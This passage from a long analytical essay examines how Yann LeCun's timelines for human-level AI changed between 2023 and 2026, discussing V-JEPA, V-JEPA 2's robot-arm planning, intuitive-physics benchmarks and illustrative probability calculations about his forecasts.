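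Most of V-JEPA's lead over DINOv2 seems to come from learning on video rather than from the joint-embedding design. Bardes and colleagues trained two otherwise similar networks on the same videos, one to predict representations and the other to predict pixels. With the encoders frozen, predicting representations was better by 5.1 points on Kinetics but only 0.2 points on Something-Something-v2. When they trained the whole network on Kinetics labels, the gap there also shrank to 0.2 points. V-JEPA had a clearer advantage in efficiency, since it processed fewer clips than the pixel-predicting models it matched or beat. LeCun told Fridman that learning representations by reconstructing images and video had been "essentially a complete failure", but these results show that the method works, although it requires processing more clips and usually performs somewhat worse.

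Even so, V-JEPA was progress on the first milestone. Two years earlier, LeCun had said that nobody had really succeeded in training a machine to represent the visual world just from video. Now he called V-JEPA the first system to learn good representations of video and mentioned preliminary signs that it could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

### Why recognition did not test planning

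A planner has to ask what would happen if it did something, and V-JEPA had no way to receive that question. Compare what the two predictors take in:

$$\text{V-JEPA: } \hat s_y=\mathrm{Pred}(s_x,\Delta_y)\qquad\qquad \text{planning: } \hat s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\Delta_y$ is the position of the hidden region and $a_t$ is an action. Given a clip of a hand beside a cup, V-JEPA could estimate what was behind a masked corner of the picture. It couldn't compare pushing the cup left with pushing it right, because it didn't take actions as input.

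The hidden and visible regions both ran through the whole clip, so the network could use later frames to fill in earlier ones, which isn't really forecasting. Bardes and colleagues also tried something closer to forecasting, in which the encoder received only parts of the first frames. Accuracy on Something-Something-v2 fell from 67.4% to 63.6% with 12 of the 16 frames available, and to 49.8% with six. A planner has no access to later frames, so the training recipe that did best on the recognition tests was quite different from the one a planner would need.

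The tests measured the encoder. After training, the classifier worked from the encoder's output, without the predictor. Bardes and colleagues inspected the predictor separately by training another network to turn its predictions into pictures. In the pictures, objects moved consistently, and some stayed the same after something had partly covered them. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers did not measure how often the predictions were right.

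Even a perfect recognition score would not show whether distances in the representation are useful for planning. Suppose an encoder describes a table with two numbers: ten times the brightness of the scene, and the position of a cup. A classifier can find the cup perfectly by ignoring the first number, but a planner that minimises squared distance to the goal uses both. One action puts the cup exactly in place, but the robot's arm casts a shadow that changes the brightness by 0.2, for a score of $(10\times 0.2)^2+0^2=4$. Another action leaves the cup one unit away and casts no shadow, for a score of $0^2+1^2=1$. The planner chooses the second action because its score is lower, so the cup ends up in the wrong place.

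LeCun called V-JEPA a "first step". He told Fridman that the next step would be to hide the later part of a video, tell the predictor what action the machine takes, such as turning a steering wheel ten degrees, and train it to predict what follows. Meta tried a version of this on robot arms in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. By his account, two years of research had produced good progress on the first milestone but no method for the fourth, hierarchical planning. He said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI".

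### A shorter forecast or a different question

Converting each statement into calendar years removes some of the confusion.

| Said | Wording | Kind of claim | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | minimum | after December 2028 |
| March 2024 | "at least a decade and probably much more" | minimum, with a later date likely | after March 2034, probably well after |
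| October 2024 | "years", "if not a decade" | rough estimate for a working design | up to about October 2034 |
| November 2024 | 5 to 10 years if everything goes great | best case | late 2029 to late 2034 |
| December 2024 | "Probably over the next decade or two" | likely date | by some point between late 2034 and late 2044 |

The best evidence that LeCun's timeline shortened is the contrast between his March and November statements. Human-level AI in 2031 would fit the November range but contradict March's "at least a decade". If both statements are taken literally, the earliest date he thought possible became more than four years earlier in the space of eight months.

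V-JEPA can't explain this, because he already knew about it in March, when he told Fridman that Meta had published the work the week before. It's also hard to find a steady trend. The December 2023 minimum already allowed for 2029, so his earliest date went from about five years away to ten and back to five. It seems more likely that he used "at least a decade" loosely to mean "a long time" than that he became much more pessimistic over the winter and changed back by the autumn.

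The date he considered likely, meanwhile, hardly moved. In March he said human-level AI was "probably much more" than a decade away, and in December he told the Security Council it would come "probably over the next decade or two." Arrival in 2040 would fit both statements. He gave his best case in November, only a few weeks before the Security Council statement. If he had come to expect human-level AI in five to ten years, he had little reason to give the Council a longer range.

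One unchanged set of beliefs could produce almost all of these answers. A forecaster might give human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within five years, 20% between five and ten, 40% between ten and twenty, and 35% after that. This person could respond to Huang's claim with "clearly not in the next 5 years" and be 95% sure. They could also say it would take five to ten years if everything goes great, since most of the earliest 25% of outcomes fall in that range. They could say it will probably happen within two decades and be 65% sure. Only "at least a decade" fits badly, because it has a 25% chance of being wrong.

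These probabilities are invented, and LeCun published none of his own, so he may have changed his mind modestly. His later caution is evidence against a large change. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted him as saying that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence". Even his best case therefore puts human-level AI after April 2031, more than a year later than the early end of the range he gave in November 2024.

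## 2025: a new paradigm in three to five years, and the V-JEPA 2 test

In December 2024, LeCun told the Security Council that AI would probably surpass people within a decade or two. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he hoped for a new way of building AI systems within three to five years. This could arrive long before a machine as capable as a person. In June 2025, his colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video and then planned the movements of a robot arm. It was the first substantial test of whether his schedule was realistic.

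### The claim at Davos

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript *Debating Technology*, an audience member asked whether anyone had a clear idea of where AI would be in five years. LeCun replied that he and his colleagues at Meta certainly knew where they were going. If their plan "succeeds with the timetable that we hope", they would have systems of a "different paradigm" within three to five years, which would be between January 2028 and January 2030. He said these systems "may have some level of common sense" and may be able to learn how the world works by watching and interacting with it.

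LeCun was predicting a working method. Earlier in the session, he had listed four things that current systems do badly: understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and complex planning. A robot that did all four about as well as a cat would count as a new paradigm by most standards, but it would still be far from human-level AI. LeCun himself distinguished between the two. He told the same questioner that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, as some people had been saying it would, but he didn't say when it would arrive.

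The prediction is nearly true by definition, because it says the systems will exist in three to five years if the plan succeeds in that time. LeCun did not say how likely that was. At the start of the session, he had said without any condition that he thought a new paradigm would emerge in the next three to five years.

He repeated the figure to Newsweek that spring. *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the opening of the interview, quotes him as saying that "if we can make this work within three to five years", the result will be a much better paradigm for systems that reason and plan. As printed, the time frame is part of the condition, so the sentence doesn't predict when the work will succeed. But he was speaking, so the punctuation is weak evidence of what he meant. With the comma after "work" instead, the sentence would forecast a better paradigm within three to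 five years, provided the approach works.

In the interview, Newsweek also paraphrases LeCun as believing that large language models will be "largely obsolete within five years". This is broader than what he said at Davos, where he gave them a shelf life of "probably three to five years". He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use them, at least as the central component of an AI system, which leaves open a supporting role. A fair test would be whether the leading AI systems still have a language model at their centre in January 2030.

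This forecast could fail even if the one about the new paradigm came true. A world model could work well on robots while people kept using language models for writing and programming. A third method could also replace language models while JEPAs failed.

In March, National Technology News covered LeCun's appearance at an Nvidia conference in *Meta chief AI scientist claims AGI will be viable in 3-5 years*. The article quotes him on terminology, open-source software and planning, but not on the date. If he did say it, human-level AI would be due between March 2028 and March 2030, by far his most optimistic forecast. But he gave the same three to five years for the new paradigm in January and again in the spring, so the article more likely applied that estimate to AGI, a much harder target, by mistake.

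### How V-JEPA 2 learned from video

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) added actions to V-JEPA, the next step LeCun had described to Fridman. The model was first trained on a large amount of video without action information, and then learned the effects of actions from a small amount of robot data.

The first stage used the same task as V-JEPA. The researchers increased the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million samples, containing more than a million hours of video and a million still images. The largest encoder had about 1 billion parameters. These and other changes raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. The extra data added 1.0 point, the larger encoder 1.5, longer training 0.8, and higher-resolution, longer clips the rest. Scores on some of these tests were already close to their ceiling, so the small gains may understate what the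 model learned.

The researchers also curated the model's training video. Most of it came from YouTube, and they kept only scenes that resembled the training sets of four standard collections, including Kinetics and Something-Something-v2. They made sure the pool contained none of the videos they would later use to test the model. When they trained a large model on a mixture with unfiltered YouTube video instead, it performed about as well for about two-thirds of the run and then got worse. The method still needed people to select the scenes, though ideally it would learn from any footage.

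One of the tests involved real forecasting. The model was given kitchen video that stopped one second before the person's next action, such as washing the sink, and a small network trained on its output made five guesses at what that action would be. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7% on a measure that gives rare and common actions equal weight. The best earlier system, which used a language model eight times the size of V-JEPA 2, scored 27.6%. Accuracy fell when the model predicted more than a second ahead.

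Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to Llama, Meta's language model. The combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on five of seven tests. This success is awkward for anyone who expects language models to become obsolete, because the JEPA was providing visual input to one.

### From video to a robot arm

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The training data was just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people remotely control a tabletop robot arm. This was less than a ten-thousandth of the amount of video used in the first stage.

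The V-JEPA 2 paper calls this video unlabelled because the model was not told what task the person was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. But the recordings do include seven numbers for each frame: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next is the action. Ordinary internet video has no such measurements, so the model could not have learned the effects of its actions from the first stage alone.

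The robot plans towards a picture of the goal, using the optimisation described earlier. The predictor also receives the seven numbers that describe the robot's hand, and a plan's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted representation and the goal's. Each representation contains $16\times16\times1408$ numbers, or about 360,000. The sampling search runs for ten rounds of 800 candidates, keeping the best ten each time. The robot then moves once, by at most about 13 centimetres, before it replans.

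In the experiments the planner looked only one action ahead. The researchers report that longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time. A short horizon is enough to reach for an object. It fails when the hand must first move away from its final position, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose a cup is at position 0 on a line, the robot's hand is at 5, and the goal picture shows both at 10. Measured by positions, the distance to the goal is

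$$|0-10|+|5-10|=15.$$

Moving the hand one step towards the cup raises this to 16, and moving it one step away lowers it to 14. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore moves the empty hand to 10 and stops there, leaving the cup at 0.

The researchers solved this by giving the robot extra pictures. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they showed it the object in the gripper, then the object near its destination, then the object in place. The program worked towards the first picture for four actions, the second for ten and the last for four. In the example, a picture of the hand at the cup makes the starting distance 5, and every step towards the cup reduces it. If the hand grips the cup on contact, a planner without the extra pictures could still find the route by considering all 15 moves together, five to the cup and ten to the destination. But with three options per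 move, it would have to consider $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, sequences.

### How often the robots succeeded

Assran and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on Franka robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings. Each arm had one ordinary, low-resolution camera. The team compared the results with those of Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on all of Droid. The table averages results from the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

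| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The differences on the cup tasks are too large to be luck, but the exact rates are uncertain. With 16 successes in 20 trials, the true rate for placing a cup could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The box results also look odd because placing the box requires grasping it, yet placing succeeded far more often than grasping alone. The two tasks probably differed in their starting positions or in what counted as success, so the rows can't simply be read as increasing in difficulty.

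Octo was a reasonable comparison because it accepts goal images, but it was about a year old. Assran and colleagues cite several newer imitation models with promising results but did not test them. The experiment is good evidence that planning with a JEPA works on a real robot, but much weaker evidence that it is the best way to control one.

The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of a robot's actions. In the laboratory where they tested both, Cosmos moved the hand to its target in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC completed the pick-and-place task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

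Cosmos examined only 80 candidates per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, but took four minutes per action instead of 16 seconds. That is 0.3 seconds per candidate against 0.002, a ratio of 150. Cosmos was also a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, so video generation alone may not explain the difference. The results don't show how Cosmos would do with an equal search, which would take 40 minutes per action on the same hardware. Even V-JEPA 2-AC needed nearly five minutes of computing for the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task that takes a person a couple of seconds.

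### What the researchers say is missing

The robot had to infer from a single camera which way was "forward" and which was "left", and its base was often out of view. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, and used it for every experiment. Their measurements showed that the model's inferred directions rotated steadily as they moved the camera around the table. With a 30-degree error, a movement meant to go 10 centimetres forward would go 8.7 centimetres forward and 5 to the side.

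Replanning corrects much of this. In the reaching tests the hand always came within 4 centimetres of its target, though not by the shortest route. As a remedy, the researchers suggest having the robot make random movements, compare them with the model's estimates and rotate future actions to match, but they didn't use this in the experiments. They use the term "zero-shot" because the model wasn't trained on data from these laboratories. The term is accurate about the data but leaves out the search for a good camera position.

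Long tasks are a deeper problem, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. In one example, the cup in the model's prediction ended slightly lower than the real one. Assran and colleagues write that pick-and-place and more complex tasks "will require further innovations in modeling" if they are to be done without sub-goals, and they name hierarchical models as a promising direction. LeCun identified the same gap in 2022.

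Having to give the robot its goal as a picture also limits practical use. Someone who wants a robot to clear a table would have to supply a picture of the cleared table from the robot's own camera, which is hard to do before the table is clear. The researchers suggest linking the model to language so that people can state the goal in words.

### Testing physics by surprise

A planner needs to know that a cup still exists when the robot's arm hides it. In February 2025, four months before V-JEPA 2, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the original V-JEPA had picked up this kind of knowledge. The paper used a method from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible.

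The researchers showed the model pairs of videos that were identical except for one event. In one video a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. At each moment the model predicts the representation of the next frames, and the distance between the predicted and actual representations is called its surprise. The model gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, for example 0.42 compared with 0.30. The comparison is made within a pair because a busy scene is harder to predict than an empty one even when nothing impossible happens.

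V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other collections. Guessing would be right half the time. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network, as did two language models that accept video. The language models had to answer a question in words, so their test was somewhat different. All the results are best cases, because the researchers used the length of preceding video that gave each model its highest score.

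V-JEPA's performance varied across physical concepts. A smaller version did much better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape, and on GRASP it recognised impossible support in 98% of pairs. It showed no clear advantage on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Results for gravity were good on GRASP but no better than an untrained network's on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow precise contacts, which a robot's hand has to get right.

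A version of the model trained on 1,289 hours of video still scored well on IntPhys, and even one trained on 128 hours did better than chance. At Davos, LeCun said that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, so 1,289 hours is about four months of a small child's waking life. The researchers conclude that a system can learn these concepts without any built-in knowledge of objects. Their results support this for simple scenes but can't show how babies learn them.

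V-JEPA also matched or beat people on the IntPhys test set, which suggested that the test had become too easy. In June 2025 Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, published a harder one with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. It includes 344 "held-out" videos for which the researchers keep the answers secret. They ran each model on these only once, with settings chosen beforehand, so these are the fairest scores:

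| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 92.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 scored only about 15% of the way from guessing to human performance. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that accepts video, equaled one video out of 344. On the easier main set, it scored slightly higher, at 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%.

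The scores on the original test also complicate the February conclusion. V-JEPA 2 did worse there than its predecessor, so more data and a newer recipe didn't automatically make it better at physics. Cosmos, a video generator, scored 85%, although the February study had found pixel prediction close to chance. Cosmos predicts in a compressed version of the picture rather than in raw pixels, but it learned that compression by reconstructing images, so a model can apparently pass the simple test without the kind of representation LeCun recommends.

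Part of the difficulty is memory. The models usually process 16 to 32 frames at a time, and the videos last about ten seconds. At eight frames per second, 16 frames cover two seconds, so if a ball spends three seconds behind a wall, the model has no frames that show it by the time it reappears. At two frames per second, 16 frames cover eight seconds, but the ball moves too far between frames for the model to follow its path. Processing more frames at once might help. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper from December, suggests another possibility, that video alone may not be enough.

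### Two milestones out of six

These results are progress on the first two 2022 milestones, learning from video and predicting the effects of actions. The models learned that hidden objects persist and that unsupported ones fall, but mostly in simple scenes. Progress was greater on predicting the effects of actions. Meta's video model before 2025 couldn't take an action as input, but its successor handled unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories with 62 hours of robot data. Still, the tests were narrow, using a cup and a box on a table, and a milestone that requires tasks "in places and with objects it has not seen" needs far more variety.

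V-JEPA 2 made little progress on the other four. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a single future, so it can't represent two ways a situation might turn out. It has no lasting memory. The researchers chose the sub-goals, supplied them as pictures and fixed how many actions the robot should spend on each, which hierarchical planning and the configurator are supposed to do.

Whether this put Meta on schedule depends on how strictly one reads the Davos claim. A generous reader could say that the new paradigm had appeared after five months, because V-JEPA 2 learned from watching and used its predictions to plan. By the stricter standard of LeCun's own list, the system had made a start on understanding the physical world and could plan one step at a time, but it had neither persistent memory nor anything most people would call reasoning. The remaining work was also the part nobody had a method for in 2022,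 so the pace of progress up to June 2025 is a poor guide to the years before 2030.

### Forecasts after V-JEPA 2

LeCun didn't shorten his forecasts after the robot results. In an interview on 8 July, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that machines would match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". He gave five years as the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He added that it could be ten years or more, and was "probably more because it's almost always harder than we think".

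Digital Watch's summary, published above the transcript, turned this into optimism about human-level AI within 5 to 10 years. In the transcript, five years is the minimum for being on a good path, and human-level AI comes after that. Both parts of LeCun's answer can hold only if researchers find the path early enough to reach human-level AI within the decade. For example, they could be on a good path by July 2030 and reach human-level AI by July 2035.

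| Said in 2025 | Target | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January | a new paradigm, if the plan keeps to its timetable | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| January | language models no longer the central component | by January 2030 |
| July | on a good path to human-level AI | July 2030 at the earliest, probably later |
| July | human-level AI or beyond | possibly by July 2035 |
| October | language models obsolete | by October 2030 |

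His July answer was more cautious than his best case of November 2024, which allowed for human-level AI by late 2029. It is also hard to reconcile with his January claim at Davos, because the January window ends six months before the earliest date on which he could imagine being on a good path. He may have meant that a new paradigm would need further work before anyone could tell whether it led to human-level AI. That distinction would be sensible, but it would make the three-to-five-year claim even less informative about when human-level AI will arrive.

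On 27 October, at a symposium in Seoul, LeCun said that language models "will become obsolete within five years", according to The Financial News (2025). He had also given five years in January, so the deadline had moved back by nine months. In July he had softened the claim, saying that language models would still have a role because they are extremely good at turning thoughts into language. In May he had said, in a remark quoted by Language Log, that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI, but he gave no date, so that claim is consistent with either deadline.

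On 6 November LeCun joined five other prominent AI figures at a Financial Times event in London. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he called learning from video and sensor data a "new challenge for the next few years". His colleagues had trained a model on a million hours of video five months earlier. He and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned against expecting anything close to human-level intelligence soon, and The Decoder quotes him as saying, "We're missing something big still". He had used almost the same words in December 2023, before Meta published V-JEPA.

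## December 2025: the forecast with its conditions spelled out

LeCun was leaving Meta when the podcast The Information Bottleneck released its interview with him, *EP20* (2025), on 15 December. In it, he said what would have to go well for his earlier five-to-ten-year estimate to come true, and how long human-level AI might take otherwise.

LeCun's most optimistic forecast starts with significant progress over the next two years in learning world models and planning with them. If that happens and no hidden obstacle appears, something close to human "or maybe dog intelligence" could follow within five to ten years. But he thought an obstacle nobody has seen yet was "very likely", in which case it might take 20 years or more.

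Counting from the interview, the two years end in December 2027, the optimistic window runs from December 2030 to December 2035, and the slow branch begins around December 2045. Neither branch covers the years between 2035 and 2045, although a moderate obstacle could easily put the date there. An obstacle that added five years to a ten-year path, for example, would move the date to 2040. LeCun was probably speaking in round numbers.

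The words "or maybe dog" also make the optimistic case much easier to satisfy. A machine that can find its way around a house but can't follow a conversation could satisfy it in 2035.

### Why an unseen obstacle is likely

AI researchers have often set a date for solving a problem before discovering the hard part. In the same interview, covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun recalled that Marvin Minsky predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, about three decades later.

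*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses an older case, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. The program treated every problem as a search for an answer that passes a test. Newell and Simon hadn't realised how quickly such searches grow. A salesman who has to visit 10 cities and return home can choose from 181,440 round trips, and a computer can check them all. With 20 cities, there are about $6\times10^{16}$ round trips.

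LeCun had worked for at least ten years on predicting video, hoping that a network trained this way would learn how the world works. He was surprised when the same kind of training succeeded with text first.

Sometimes the expected difficulty doesn't appear. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat the best players, and DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. A kitchen robot has neither advantage, so chess in the 1960s is the more worrying precedent.

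The length of the slow branch is easier to dispute than its likelihood. The 20-year estimate seems to assume that research continues at roughly its present speed. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Much of the work of inventing a new learning method is in those two fields. He also told Manyika that AI would serve scientists as "a staff of diligent research assistants". If such assistants doubled the pace, 20 years of research would take ten and end in 2035. They would help less if progress depended on slow experiments with robots.

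### From cat to dog to human

LeCun often describes AI progress as moving from cat level to dog level to human level, and according to the podcast's show notes, the hardest problem in AI is reaching dog level, not human level. He told Manyika that "advanced machine intelligence", the phrase behind AMI Labs' name, means the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, not necessarily human-level intelligence, so a dog-level machine would already be a success by his definition.

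Evolution offers some support for his view. Nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old, while the human and chimpanzee lineages split only about 7 million years ago. Animals at least as clever as dogs existed by then, so the distinctively human part took about 1% of the time.

AI systems have passed bar exams and won medals at mathematical Olympiads, but they can't do many things that any cat can. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that many animals can plan down to the most basic levels and language models cannot.

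A dog that sees a ball roll behind a sofa will often walk round the sofa to find it. The dog has to remember that the ball exists, move away from where it last saw the ball, and choose the route itself. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, could pick up a cup and put it elsewhere only because the researchers supplied a picture for each stage.

But the last step, from dog to human, may be harder than evolutionary timescales suggest. A cat has about 250 million neurons in its cerebral cortex, a dog about 530 million and a person about 16 billion. A dog therefore has roughly twice as many as a cat, and a person about 30 times as many as a dog. If the difference between dogs and people is mainly the number of neurons, engineers might be able to match it by building a bigger network, which they are good at. If the extra neurons are also organised differently, engineers would first need to discover how.

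LeCun's standard example of hierarchical planning, a trip from New York to Paris, also casts doubt on the claim that dog level is the hardest step, because no dog can plan such a trip. A dog-level machine could therefore pass the first two or three milestones of 2022 and still lack most of the fourth, along with a configurator that can break up an unfamiliar task. The claim assumes that dogs already have simple versions of these abilities and that extending them is easy.

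Demis Hassabis's reply to LeCun in their argument over whether human intelligence is general also bears on the size of this gap. According to The Decoder, Hassabis found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that "were evolved for hunter gathering". Dogs have invented nothing comparable, which suggests the gap is large. But since people did this with brains that evolved for hunting, much of the difference may come from knowledge passed down over generations. A machine could acquire that knowledge quickly from the written record, provided it could understand it.

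### Adding language

LeCun expects language to be easy to add to a machine with dog-level intelligence. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) quotes him as saying that language has turned out to be easy for machines to understand, while the real world has not. Language models already exist, so nobody would have to develop this part from scratch.

Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, which also suggests that language is partly separate from the rest of thought. But these patients had used language for decades before the stroke, so their abilities don't show that a mind could develop the same concepts without it.

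Experiments with animals are less encouraging. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than 1,000 toys, and trainers taught chimpanzees over a hundred signs, but neither held anything like a human conversation. Vocabulary alone evidently isn't enough. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can attach a complete language model to a machine but not to a dog.

Connecting the language model to the world model may be the hard part. Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Don't clear the table, the guests are coming back on Thursday." The language model can parse the sentence, but the planner needs a future state to aim for. A dog-level world model can represent plates and people in a room, but not Thursday or an absent guest who is expected back, so the language model has nothing to connect those words to. Researchers would have to extend the world model to cover dates,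 promises, money and much else that only people deal with, which could be most of the remaining work.

Meta's experiments covered only the easier direction, from video to language. Connecting V-JEPA 2 to Llama let the combined system answer questions about videos, but the robot planner still took its goals as images.

LeCun used to rate the language part less highly. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"* reports his complaint that systems trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of reading still couldn't work out that if A equals B, then B equals A. Seeing the physical world wouldn't obviously fix that failure of simple logic. If language models have since improved enough for LeCun to call language easy, the case that adding it would take little work is stronger than it was in 2023.

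### Gradual progress

LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. In Seoul he argued that AI develops step by step across many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. The history of deep learning partly supports him. He told Manyika that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gave deep learning as an example.

In the same conversation, LeCun was struck by how quickly deep learning took over speech recognition. Within eighteen months of the first papers, basically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network. Image recognition made the same switch within months in 2013. Both changes followed decades of research, but someone watching only the products would have had little warning. World models could follow the same course, with slow progress in laboratories until one method works well enough for everyone to copy.

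His other two assumptions make a gradual finish less likely. If reaching dog level is the hardest step and language is easy to add, the last step to human level should be short. If AI research followed evolution's proportions and took from 1950 to 2035 to reach dog level, it would reach human level about a year later. Engineering need not follow those proportions, but LeCun can't easily claim both that the last step is small and that people will have many years to watch it happen. He said in 2023 that cat-level or dog-level AI would come years before human-level AI, which fits better with a difficult last step.

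### One chance in four, and a median of 2047

LeCun didn't put numbers on his branches, so the following ones are invented. Suppose "very likely" means a 75% chance of an unseen obstacle. The optimistic branch can then have a probability of at most 25%, and less if the two years of progress might not happen even without an obstacle. Give it the full 25%, and suppose a forecaster assigns these chances of human-level AI within each branch:

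| By the end of | Optimistic branch | Slow branch | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 4% | 18% |
| 2040 | 84% | 12% | 30% |
| 2045 | 92% | 28% | 44% |
| 2050 | 96% | 48% | 60% |

The probability in the optimistic branch is only 60% by 2035 because, even in that branch, research may have produced only a dog-level machine by then. The overall figure is an average across the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, as in the earlier example.

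The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The overall chance rises from 44% at the end of 2045 to 60% at the end of 2050, so if it rises steadily, the median is in late 2047.

A forecaster with a median of 2047 can still honestly say "within a decade if things go well", because that statement describes only the optimistic case, while the median also reflects the possibility that things don't go well.

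A best case also doesn't show how likely its branch is. The median would move to late 2041 if the optimistic branch had a one in two chance, and to early 2050 if it had a one in ten chance. The forecaster could use the same sentence about the next decade in all three cases.

The two-year condition lets people revise these numbers long before 2035. Suppose the forecaster thought there was an even chance of significant progress by December 2027. If the progress came, the optimistic branch would rise from 25% to 50%, and the median would move from 2047 to 2041. If it didn't, the optimistic branch would be ruled out, and the median would move to just after 2050. But LeCun gave no test for "significant" progress, so in December 2027 people could disagree about which revision to make.

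### Reports that leave out a branch

The headline "LeCun sees human-level AI within ten years" would omit the branch that holds three-quarters of the probability in this example. Most readers would take it to mean better-than-even odds, rather than the forecaster's 18%. The headline "20 years or more" would also mislead them, because it reflects only the slow branch, which gives a 4% chance by 2035.

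Press coverage has left out one branch of the forecast or the other. A month before the interview, Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun*, wrote that world models might take about a decade to mature and gave no slower alternative. A reader could easily mistake this for a forecast of human-level AI, although a mature world model would be only one part of a human-level system. *The LLM Revolution Is Over, Physical AI Is Coming* (2026), an unsigned web summary of an interview at Davos in January, reports that LeCun expected human-level AI within ten years and doesn't mention an obstacle. Capacity summed up another interview by concluding that human-level AI is not coming any time soon.

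The Decoder's article on the December interview quotes LeCun as calling people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional", but leaves out both branches of his own forecast. It does include a date from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who said that "minimal AGI", meaning agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis, who runs the same company, called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Both statements can be true if minimal AGI is a much lower target or progress is very fast.

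LeCun gave his shortest answer at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he replied "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). He presumably meant his lifetime. He was 65, and a man of that age in France can expect to live roughly another 20 years, so the remark fits the slow branch. But superintelligence is harder to achieve than human-level AI, and "possibly" does not rule out the optimistic branch.

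## 2026: AMI Labs' schedule and what it has delivered

In February 2026, LeCun said that superintelligence might not come in his lifetime. Weeks later, his new company, AMI Labs, announced a billion-dollar funding round. A company has to tell customers, investors and recruits what it plans to do in the nearer term, and the dates AMI Labs gave in 2026 are for models, industrial trials and products. None of these needs human-level AI, so outsiders should be able to check them much earlier than LeCun's older forecasts.

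### Who runs the company and who paid for it

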